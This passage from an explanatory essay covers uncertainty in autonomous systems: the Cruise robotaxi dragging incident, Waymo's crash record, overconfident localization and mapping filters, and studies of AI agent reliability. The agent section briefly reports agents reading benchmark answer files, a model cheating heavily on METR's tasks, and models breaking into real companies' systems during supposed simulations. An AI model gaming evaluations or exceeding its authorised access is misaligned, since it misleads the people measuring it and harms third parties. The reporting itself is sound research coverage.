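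Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the taxi's software had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the impact. Exponent also concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. The taxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before hitting her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

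The pedestrian then dropped below the laser sensor's view, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, and the taxi's left wheel ran over her before the car stopped. The software misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision. After a side collision, Cruise's design called for the car to move out of traffic instead of staying put. It drove towards the side of the road at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h), dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres), as Smart Cities Dive reports.

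The pedestrian's feet and lower legs remained visible to one sensor, a wide-angle camera on the car's left side, from the impact until the final stop. Exponent found that the software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them, according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* lists two more errors from the same analysis, one about which part of the car had hit her and the other about where the car was.

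This accident fits the pattern of early commitment better than the Tempe crash does. The software may have calculated probabilities, but the manoeuvre followed from one classification of the collision. A Bayes filter with an accurate model of the car's blind spots would not have treated the woman's disappearance as a sign that she had gone, because a person under the car would also be invisible to the laser. A stationary taxi obstructs traffic and might cause another collision, but a moving one can kill a person underneath it. A rule like Minerva's 1% limit would have kept the taxi still even if the probability of a person underneath was small.

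The software had been tracking a pedestrian directly in front of the car until the moment of impact. A simpler rule, that the car must never move after such a collision, might have worked as well and would have needed no probabilities, but someone would have had to foresee the situation. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, records that Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because its collision detection could make a car pull over when it should stay still, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground.

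A human driver hit the woman first and then fled. In its report, Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, among other things, for how Cruise handled the aftermath. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying in part that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident.

### Waymo's crash record

The largest public record of driverless cars comes from Waymo, a taxi service owned by Google's parent company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same places.

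| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The human benchmark starts from police records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. The rates count each vehicle in a crash rather than each crash. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. The fair comparison for a single Waymo car is the rate per vehicle, which here is one crash per 100 miles.

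Waymo also adjusts for crashes that people never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported, so Waymo raises the benchmark for reported injuries. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the other two benchmarks this way, which if anything makes the human drivers look safer than they are.

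The comparison has limits, most of which Waymo acknowledges. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, although people crash more often late at night. It includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with sober, attentive drivers. Waymo says nobody has reliable figures for how many miles those drivers cover. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56, but the benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco, so the reduction is 90% there and 71% in Phoenix.

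Waymo produces these figures about its own cars, but outsiders can check much of the work. The crash data come from federally required reports and are free to download. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied the same approach to the first 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, and the method has passed peer review. The gap is too large to be statistical noise. The serious-injury rate implies about three crashes, against an expected 57 or so, and allowing for chance, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

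We can learn much less from the record about why the cars are safe. Waymo's cars have many sensors, never get tired and never look at a phone, and any of these could explain much of the difference from human drivers. Crash totals can't separate these effects from the effect of representing uncertainty, or show whether a driving system trained end to end would have done as well. They do show that a machine can reach a low rate of serious failures on crowded streets, where people are far less predictable than the walls of an office.

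The injury rate implies that Waymo's cars had still been in about 180 crashes with a reported injury by June 2026, or one every 1.5 million miles, regardless of who was at fault. The mix of crash types seems to differ from the benchmark's. Crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, with 15 instead of an expected 404, and crashes with pedestrians were 93% below it, with 7 instead of 93. Rear-end collisions were only 48% below it, with 88 instead of 169, and make up nearly half of the total. Better software may not be able to prevent some of these, because a car can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind, but the totals do not show how often Waymo's car was the one in front.

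The totals leave out other failures. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, because police records leave out vehicles that were not hit. If one of its cars brakes suddenly and two other vehicles collide while avoiding it, the comparison omits the crash. It also omits cases in which a car stops and blocks the road. Cruise's taxis had drawn complaints for doing this, and for getting in the way of emergency vehicles, well before the accident in San Francisco.

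## When do systems that represent uncertainty still fail?

A program can maintain a belief and still be confidently wrong. It may count the same evidence several times, approximate its probabilities badly, drop the true state from its set of possibilities by chance, or never have included it in that set. The stored probabilities still add up to 100% in all of these cases, so they look just like those of a program that is working well.

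### Counting the same evidence twice

The Bayes filter treats the errors in different readings as independent once the state is fixed. In the Tiger problem, the robot's microphone indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Suppose its errors come from an echo that doesn't change while the robot stands there, so repeated sounds are either all right or all wrong. If the robot hears the tiger on the left five times, the filter multiplies the odds by 0.85 ÷ 0.15 five times and reports 99.98% confidence, or about a 1 in 5,800 risk of error. The true risk is still 15%, about 1 in 7, because the four repeats added no information.

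In this case the robot would do better without the filter. It waits for a lead of two before opening a door, and the echo always produces that lead after two sounds. The door it opens is safe 85% of the time, so it averages −8.5 points, including the points lost by listening. Opening a door after the first sound would average −7.5.

Museum crowds caused the same problem for laser scanners. A visitor standing close to a robot blocks many neighbouring beams, often for several scans in a row. The sensor model allowed for an occasional unknown object, but it treated each blocked beam as independent of the others. Fox and colleagues explain that people nearby usually made the program more confident that the robot was close to an obstacle on the map, so it quickly lost track of the robot's true position. Minerva lost its position twice in Washington when people blocked its sensors for long periods.

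A complete solution would add every visitor's position to the state, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of such variables. Fox and colleagues instead discarded suspicious readings with a *distance filter*, which relies on the fact that a person in front of a laser can only shorten the reading. For each reading, the filter calculates the probability that it is shorter than the map predicts, averaged over every position in the belief, and discards the reading if this exceeds 99%. Suppose the map has a wall 230 cm away and the robot is sure of its position. A reading of 100 cm is then almost certainly too short, and the filter discards it. If the belief is split evenly between that position and one where the wall is 100 cm away, the average is only about 75%, and the filter keeps the reading.

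Rhino had used a different filter, which kept only readings that made the belief more certain. Fox and colleagues developed the distance filter after studying Rhino's one collision from faulty localization, when its position error slightly exceeded a 30 cm safety margin. They then replayed Rhino's recorded sensor data through the same localization program with each filter and with none. One recording covered 2 hours in the closed museum, and the other covered 4.8 hours at peak times, when people corrupted more than half of the readings for long stretches. They counted the robot as lost when the program's estimate of its position was off by more than 45 cm for at least 20 seconds. In another test, they altered the data to simulate someone turning the robot around and shifting it at random moments.

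| | No filter | Rhino's filter | Distance filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time lost, closed museum | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Time lost, crowded museum | 26.8% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Time lost, crowded museum with displacements | 39.5% | 72.8% | 7.8% |
| Average time to recover from a displacement in the crowd | 269 seconds | 1,310 seconds | 235 seconds |

All three versions stored the same kind of belief, but in the crowd the version without a filter was lost for about 77 minutes and the version with the distance filter for about three and a half. Fox and colleagues derived the "true" path from the programs' own estimates and checked it by eye, but errors in that path are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

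Rhino's filter worked well as long as the robot's belief about its position was right. After the robot was displaced, the filter discarded readings that contradicted the old position, and the robot took about 22 minutes to recover. The distance filter also depends on the belief, but it keeps readings that are longer than expected, and a lost robot will usually get some of those.

### Thousands of points, one error

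Current software still treats shared errors as independent. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski, 2026) tested four filters that track a vehicle's position, mainly from laser scans, on 67 recorded routes. On one route, the filter Fast-LIO2 matched about 5,700 points per scan to its map and assumed an independent error of about 3 cm in each. If the errors were independent, the combined uncertainty would be 0.7 mm. The actual error was about 6 cm. A calibration fault, a timing offset or drift in the map shifts every point in a scan together, so adding more points doesn't average the error out.

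Across the routes, the four filters calculated standard deviations that were about 10 to 3,000 times too small. Their 90% confidence regions almost never contained the true position. In an urban tunnel, one filter calculated its precision to be in centimetres when its error was on the scale of a kilometre.

The reported precision depended almost entirely on the number of matched points and on a noise setting engineers had chosen in advance. It did not depend on how badly the scan fitted the map, so the reported uncertainty did not grow when the vehicle got lost. The uncertainty in these filters is explicit because another program can read it, but it contains almost no information about the current scene.

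One repair is to give the sensor data less weight. *Robust Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots* (Thrun, Fox and colleagues, 2000) suggests using only a subset of the laser beams when people block several at once. For Fast-LIO2 on the route above, Rønning and colleagues calculated that the filter would have to treat each scan as only one or two independent points to close the gap. They also tried adding an error shared by the whole scan, but closing the gap required an implausible 1.1 metres. They concluded that the missing uncertainty was in the map, which all four filters treat as exact.

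### Overconfidence from approximation

A Kalman filter can become overconfident even when sensor errors are independent, because its formulas are exact only if readings depend linearly on the state. Relationships that involve directions and angles are nonlinear, so the standard filter for mapping replaces each curve with its tangent line at the current best guess of the state.

*A Counter Example to the Theory of Simultaneous Localization and Map Building* (Julier and Uhlmann, 2001) shows that a filter can become overconfident even when the vehicle never moves. The vehicle repeatedly measures the distance and direction of a beacon. These readings show where the beacon is relative to the vehicle, but they contain no information about which way the vehicle faces on the map. Its heading uncertainty should therefore stay at the initial 5 degrees, but in a simulation the filter reduced it to less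 than about 1.2 degrees. The beacon was 120 metres away, and at that distance an error of 5 degrees amounts to more than 10 metres.

The filter becomes overconfident because it recomputes its linear approximation after each reading. The new slope no longer matches the one it used when it first added the beacon to the map, and its formulas treat the mismatch as information about the heading. Julier and Uhlmann proved that a stationary vehicle with this kind of sensor always ends up with an overconfident map. Increasing the sensor noise assumed by the filter does not help.

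They also simulated a vehicle driving in circles among five beacons. Its errors stayed within the limits the filter calculated for the first 3,000 steps, but the map became inconsistent before step 5,000. Most experiments published at the time reported only a few hundred steps, and the few long ones used a compass, which slows the problem by measuring the heading directly.

*Affine EKF* (2024) recounts how Tim Bailey and others then confirmed in simulation that the standard filter eventually becomes overconfident, and found that better approximations of the curve do not prevent it. Later researchers traced this overconfidence to information that the filter creates in directions the sensors can't measure, and found the same fault in legged robots and camera-based navigation. Several repairs redefine the error so that these directions stay fixed as the estimate changes. *An EKF-SLAM algorithm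 with consistency properties* (2015) compares the standard filter with a repaired one in a single simulated run. The standard filter's heading error left its 99% limits while the limits kept narrowing, and the repaired filter did not have this problem.

### Tests for overconfidence

The usual test is the *normalised estimation error squared*, or NEES. In one dimension, the tester divides the error by the standard deviation the filter reported, squares the result and averages over many runs. The average should be about 1. If it is 4, the errors are typically twice as large as the filter reports. With several dimensions, the expected value is the number of dimensions, though some researchers rescale it to 1.

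The repaired filters pass this test. *T-ESKF* (2025) compared several filters for navigation with a camera and motion sensors over 1,000 simulated runs, and every filter's average approached 1 except the standard filter's. *Equivariant Filter Transformations for Consistent and Efficient Visual--Inertial Navigation* (2026) reports a similarly close match to theory for another repaired filter, also over 1,000 runs. However, simulated noise usually follows the filter's assumptions, so a filter could pass the test and still treat correlated errors as independent on a real vehicle.

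NEES also requires the true position, which a robot in service doesn't have. A related test, the *normalised innovation squared* (NIS), compares each sensor reading with the filter's prediction of it. The two tests can give opposite results. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) describes a simulated system that tracks drones using mobile-phone signals. Its filter averaged 0.55 on NIS, where 3 was expected, so it appeared to overstate its uncertainty. On NEES it averaged 23.29, where 4 was expected, so its variances were about six times too small. Changing the assumed sensor noise could not fix both scores, because it moves them in the same direction.

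Rønning and colleagues propose a test for overconfidence that doesn't require knowing the true position. It compares the estimates of two filters run on the same data. If one filter reports a standard deviation of 1 millimetre and the other 2, their estimates should rarely differ by more than about 5 millimetres. If they regularly differ by 20, at least one filter is overconfident. The test assumes that the filters' errors do not tend to go in opposite directions. Agreement proves little, since both filters may share an error from the same sensor. All three pairs of laser filters in the comparison failed the test on the easier routes.

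Sansoni and Tosetti (2026) argue in *The SLAM Confidence Trap* that such tests have become rare in research on simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). They argue that benchmarks introduced in 2012 rewarded accurate paths and ignored whether the reported uncertainty was right. Their evidence includes a count of the terms that papers mention, which is only a rough guide to what researchers tested. But the laser results fit the argument. On the easier routes, three of the four filters were typically within about 25 centimetres of the true position, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

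### How a particle filter loses the truth

A particle filter redraws its samples at random, which can eliminate even a position that fits the readings as well as any other. Suppose a robot waits at a spot where its readings fit two places equally well, and the filter has 50 samples in each. Because each redraw is random, the split drifts, perhaps to 53 and 47 and then to 58 and 42, until one place has no samples left. If the program redraws after every reading, this takes about 140 readings on average. The filter then assigns all the probability to one place, which is the wrong one half the time.

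With 1,000 samples, the loss would take about ten times as long. Redrawing only when the samples' weights have become uneven takes less computation. In this example the weights stay even, so the samples would still cover both places.

The loss is worse in mapping, where each sample carries a whole route and map. Every redraw deletes some samples and copies others. With 100 samples and a redraw at each step, all of them will typically descend from a single sample about 200 steps back, or fewer if the weights are uneven. They then share one version of the early map, so the filter has no record of how uncertain that part was. *Consistency of the FastSLAM algorithm* (Bailey, Nieto and Nebot, 2006) found that a well-known mapper of this kind always becomes overconfident in the long run, however many samples it uses.

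Very accurate sensors can also cause failures. If the nearest sample is 5 centimetres from the true position and the sensor's standard deviation is 1 centimetre, the sample's weight is about four millionths of that of a sample at the true position. Thrun and colleagues note that the basic method fails completely with a perfect sensor. One fix is to set the sensor noise in the program higher than its real value.

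Once no samples remain near the true position, the random slip added at each movement is too small to move one across the building. Adding a few samples at random positions solves this. Suppose all 1,000 samples are in the wrong stretch of the ten-stretch corridor, and the program moves 10 of them to random stretches before each reading. On average, one lands in the right stretch. When the sensor registers a door where only the right stretch has one, that sample gets eight times the weight of those in the wrong stretch, and the next redraw makes about eight copies of it. After four such readings, most of the samples are in the right stretch.

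Thrun and colleagues call adding random samples mathematically questionable because the set no longer approximates the correct probabilities. This is true if the robot can only move by its wheels. But if there is a small chance that someone will "kidnap" the robot by picking it up and putting it down anywhere, the prediction step should scatter some samples at random. The more practical objection is that few random samples on a large floor land close enough to the true position to help. They therefore drew some samples from positions that fitted the latest reading, then weighted them by how well they agreed with the previous belief and the robot's movement. They report that this recovered from kidnapping faster than any earlier version and worked with as few as 50 samples.

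Grids can save computation without deleting any cells. Fox and colleagues updated only the cells whose probability was above a low threshold, usually less than 5% of the total once the robot had found its position. They assumed that each reading fitted the remaining cells about as well as average. When the robot was lost, the readings fitted the active cells worse than average, so the inactive cells gained probability until they passed the threshold and the program began updating them again.

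### When the true state is missing from the model

A filter can't assign probability to a possibility that its program leaves out. If someone carries the corridor robot to another floor with doors in different places, the filter still divides 100% among the ten stretches on its map. The stretch that best fits the readings may get nearly all of it, even though the robot isn't in any of the ten. A long run of readings with unusually low P(o), the probability the filter gave each reading before it arrived, suggests that something is missing from the program but doesn't identify what.

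In *Design, Implementation and Exploitation of a New Fully Autonomous Tour Guide Robot*, Siegwart, Arras and colleagues criticised Rhino and Minerva for relying on raw distance readings, which they considered too sensitive to changes around the robot. Their own robot, RoboX, searched the possible matches between the features it detected and those on its map, and they wrote that it "cannot get lost anymore". Yet at the Swiss exhibition the robots often lost their position when people moved them by hand, because the program's model of movement did not allow for such large pushes.

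Attackers can exploit a similar gap with forged satellite signals. Sansoni and Tosetti describe attacks in which an aircraft's navigation system drifts off course as it repeatedly corrects its position using forged data. If a filter's model allows for noisy signals but not forged ones, the filter will treat steady forged signals as highly reliable.

Map-building programs often leave out the possibility that a match is false. Most modern ones store the route as a chain of positions. When the robot recognises a place it has visited before, the program records a match between two of those positions, which pulls them together on the map. The program then looks for the map that best fits all the matches. The basic method treats every match as true, so a false one distorts the map. The false match also lowers the calculated uncertainty, because the program counts it as one more measurement.

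Niko Sünderhauf and Peter Protzel added this possibility in *Switchable Constraints for Robust Pose Graph SLAM* (2012). Each match gets a switch, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the strength of its spring, and turning a match off adds a small penalty. Suppose a robot recognises four doors after completing a loop. Three matches imply the same correction to its position, and the fourth, which is false, implies a correction 4 metres larger. If all four have a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the ordinary method averages the four corrections and puts the robot 1 metre out. The total strain, measured as the sum of squared errors in standard deviations, is then 300. With switches, the program can turn off the false match for a penalty of about 1, and the position stays almost exactly right. The match remains in memory, so the program can turn it back on if later readings support it.

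The method depends on other evidence to expose the false match. In a building with evenly spaced doors, three false matches might be consistent with one another and outweigh the true one. If the penalty is too small, the program may also reject true matches that would have corrected drift.

Later methods kept the idea but changed how they calculate each match's strength. Dynamic covariance scaling, published by Pratik Agarwal and colleagues in 2013, computes the strength directly from how badly the match fits, so the program has no extra switches to solve for. Graduated non-convexity, from Heng Yang and colleagues in 2020, starts by giving every match full strength and gradually becomes stricter, which makes the result less dependent on the initial guess. All of these methods still produce a single best map. They are more robust because they can withdraw a match, which doesn't require storing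 a probability for every alternative map.

### What an overconfident belief does to decisions

Suppose a robot follows Minerva's 1% rule for hazards, and a planned move would take it to a spot half a metre from a staircase. If the standard deviation of its position estimate is 25 centimetres, the chance of ending up on the stairs is about 2%, so the robot stays away. But if its program understates the standard deviation by a factor of 24, as the least overconfident of the four laser filters typically did on the easier routes, the calculated risk is practically zero, and the robot moves, just as it would with a point estimate.

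A stored probability therefore helps only if it is roughly right and leaves some room for being wrong.

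## How often do today's AI agents fail, and in what ways?

An AI agent can misread its situation, much as a robot can mistake one door for another. Explicit uncertainty might prevent the failures that result, but it would do little about the rest. The case for it therefore depends on how often agents fail and how many of those failures begin with a misreading. Researchers have measured failure rates on several sets of tasks, but the causes of failure are much harder to establish.

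### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first was a set of 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The second was τ-bench's airline set, which simulates a customer service desk where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. The study used only 26 of the set's original 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys.

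After the five basic runs of each task, the researchers varied the conditions. They reworded each instruction in five ways, made tool calls fail with a 20% probability, and changed the data format, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". They also collected the agents' confidence ratings and had another language model check the transcripts for broken rules.

From these runs they calculated twelve measures, in four groups:

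- **Consistency** (four measures): whether repeated runs end the same way, use the same kinds of action, take the actions in the same order and consume similar resources.
- **Robustness** (three): how much of an agent's accuracy survives tool faults, format changes and rewording.
- **Predictability** (three): calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which is based on the average squared gap between confidence and outcome and reflects both.
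- **Safety** (two): how often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the violations could do.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome, 0.36 if one run differs from the rest, and 0.04 if two do. An earlier draft of the study used a formula that scored every mixed result as zero. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, four readers independently spotted the mistake. The corrected score is still slightly too high with so few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt should score 0, but it would average 0.2, because five runs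 can't split evenly between success and failure.

### What improved and what did not

The dashboard lists scores for each agent, averaged over the two benchmarks.

| Measure | Lowest of the 15 agents | Highest of the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
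| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

The size of this gap depends partly on the scale. Most agents scored close to 1 for robustness to faults and format changes, so those measures had little room to rise and kept the overall average nearly flat. The overall score rises from 0.69 for the lowest-ranked agent to 0.87 for the highest-ranked, which cuts the shortfall from a perfect score by more than half. Between the same two agents, the failure rate falls by about 70%, from 83% to 25%. Compared this way, reliability still lags, but by less than in the raw scores.

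The separate measures are more informative. The agent with the best outcome consistency, 0.87, had mixed results on somewhere between 14% and 20% of tasks. The agent that scored 0.55 had mixed results on somewhere between 47% and 70%. The least accurate agent scored 0.80, better than most of the others, because it failed most tasks every time.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The discrimination score is the share of success-and-failure pairs in which the agent gave the success higher confidence, so random ratings would score about 0.5. The most accurate agent on the dashboard completed 80% of its tasks and had a discrimination score of 0.54. A supervisor who used that agent's confidence to choose which tasks to check would catch few more failures than one who chose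 at random.

The agents handled broken tools well but ordinary changes in wording less well. The top-ranked agent lost no accuracy when tools failed but lost 16% of its accuracy when the instructions were paraphrased. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of solving a task. Across repeated runs, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order.

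In the customer service tasks, the newest models broke fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

Performance also varied a good deal between the benchmarks. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 63% accuracy and 0.61 consistency on one benchmark, and 80% and 0.84 on the other. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, and another might have produced different results. The language model that judged safety could make mistakes, and the choice of measures was partly subjective. Setting the temperature to zero may have made some agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

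The benchmarks also had faults. While auditing the GAIA software, the Princeton team found that agents could open a file containing the answers. In many cases, an agent went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the answers. The team closed these routes before publishing its final results.

In late November 2026, the dashboard still listed the same 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The dashboard has no results for later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't show whether they are more reliable.

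### How long a task can an agent complete?

An agent's failure rate means little without knowing how hard the tasks were. METR, a research non-profit, measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled professionals need to complete it, which it calls the task's length. Its current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs an agent about six times on each task and fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

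METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. These horizons measure how long the tasks take humans, and agents usually finish much faster. The estimates are rough. For example, in January 2026, METR (2026) put the horizon of the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

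METR added horizons for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April 2026, but it has no solid figure for newer models. The last model on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026 with a warning that METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. R&D World reports that METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested. The 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if it discarded them. METR considered none of these figures robust.

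Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* estimates that the 50% horizon has still doubled about every 129 days since 2023. It also reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs originally scored as successes, so undetected cheating could inflate the longest horizons.

A longer time horizon doesn't always mean a proportionally better agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR also cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring,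 and that agents do worse on messier tasks.

### From 50% success to 99%

A 50% success rate is far too low for most unsupervised work. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed a way to calculate the 99% horizon from the 50% horizon.

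Ord assumed a *constant hazard*, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a task's length is the time a human would need to do it. The success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer. For example, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This would happen if a task were a chain of steps that all had to succeed and the agent could not recover from a mistake, as with the robot that had to get 20 junctions right.

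If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h). Solving for the length at which an agent succeeds with probability p gives:

t = h × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

For 99% success, ln(0.99) ÷ ln(0.5) is 0.0145, so the task length t is about 1/69 of the horizon h. For 99.9% it is about h/690, and each additional nine in the success rate divides the length by about ten. An agent with a horizon of 12 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes.

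The model fitted early data fairly well. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in METR's original study, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered within the margin of error. For Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio is only about 10%.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard after a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used a curve with one more parameter, k, which changes the formula to 0.5^((t/h)^k). If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if it is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon shrinks to about h/1,160. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the two versions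 give these task lengths:

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

METR's 80% estimate for Opus 4.6 is 1 hour 10 minutes, which is closer to the right-hand column. But Ord notes that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and can imply a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain". The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found adds to the doubt, because shortening a task from 30 minutes to 2 may hardly improve an agent's chance of success.

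It is also unclear whether the hazard falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent would complete 59% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, it would then complete 35% of two-hour tasks, but in this example it completes 47%, because nearly all its successes at that length come from the easy half. The combined curve looks like a falling hazard even though the hazard is constant in every task. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that success rates at different task lengths can't rule it out.

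Zhao then used METR's repeated runs of the same task, which contain more information. These runs gave no evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, they suggested that the hazard rises as the task goes on, as it would if mistakes accumulated. That conclusion assumes that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task, and Zhao tested this assumption separately. In one experiment, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, did chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. It got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but got the same 24 steps right in only 573 when they began a 48-step chain.

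Most of the difference came from the longer list of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave the model the second half as a separate task, starting from the correct value, its error rate fell back to about the level of a short chain. A second open model also did worse on the same steps when they were part of a longer task. Arithmetic chains are not agent work, but these results suggest that multiplying success rates from short tasks could overestimate performance on long ones.

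### Systematic and erratic errors

METR found that some of an agent's failures recur on every attempt, while others happen on only some attempts. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it completed the mixed tasks half the time, about two thirds of its failed runs came from tasks it never completed, where running the agent again would not help.

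Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data had the same result on every run, either all passes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, about 60% should have. Pass-or-fail results therefore look more systematic than erratic, though some sets may have failed on every run because the task was broken rather than because of the agent.

Pass-or-fail results can hide erratic behaviour, because an agent may fail the same task in five different ways. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, looks at the errors themselves and divides them into two parts:

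error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of an error and variance is the part that changes between runs. The paper defines *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a customer is owed a refund of $100. An agent that pays $120 every time has a bias of 20 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0%. An agent that pays $80 half the time and $120 the other half is right on average, so its bias is 0. Its variance is 400, and its incoherence is 100%. For an agent that alternates between $100 and $120, the squared bias and the variance are both 100, so the incoherence is 50%. The first two agents have the same average squared error, but subtracting $20 from every payment would correct only the first.

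The Anthropic researchers found that errors tended to become more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. In a synthetic test, variance came to dominate as models grew larger. The researchers expect failures dominated by bias to look like steady pursuit of a wrong objective, and failures dominated by variance to look like industrial accidents. These findings fit the Princeton result that larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones. They are also compatible with METR's unanimous results, since a model can fail a hard task every time but in different ways.

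The distinction doesn't show whether an agent dropped a possibility too soon. The robot in the ten-stretch corridor had three equally likely positions after its first door reading. If its program always picks the lowest-numbered one, it makes the same mistake on every run that starts in stretch 4, which is pure bias. If the program picks at random, its errors vary, but in both cases the robot commits to one position too early.

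### Three kinds of failure

Sorting failures by cause is more useful for judging whether explicit uncertainty would help. An agent may have a *mistaken view of the situation* and act sensibly given that view. In 2026, for example, several models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations. An agent may make an *erratic slip*, getting something wrong that it would usually get right. Or it may have the facts right but have *misunderstood or overridden the goal*.

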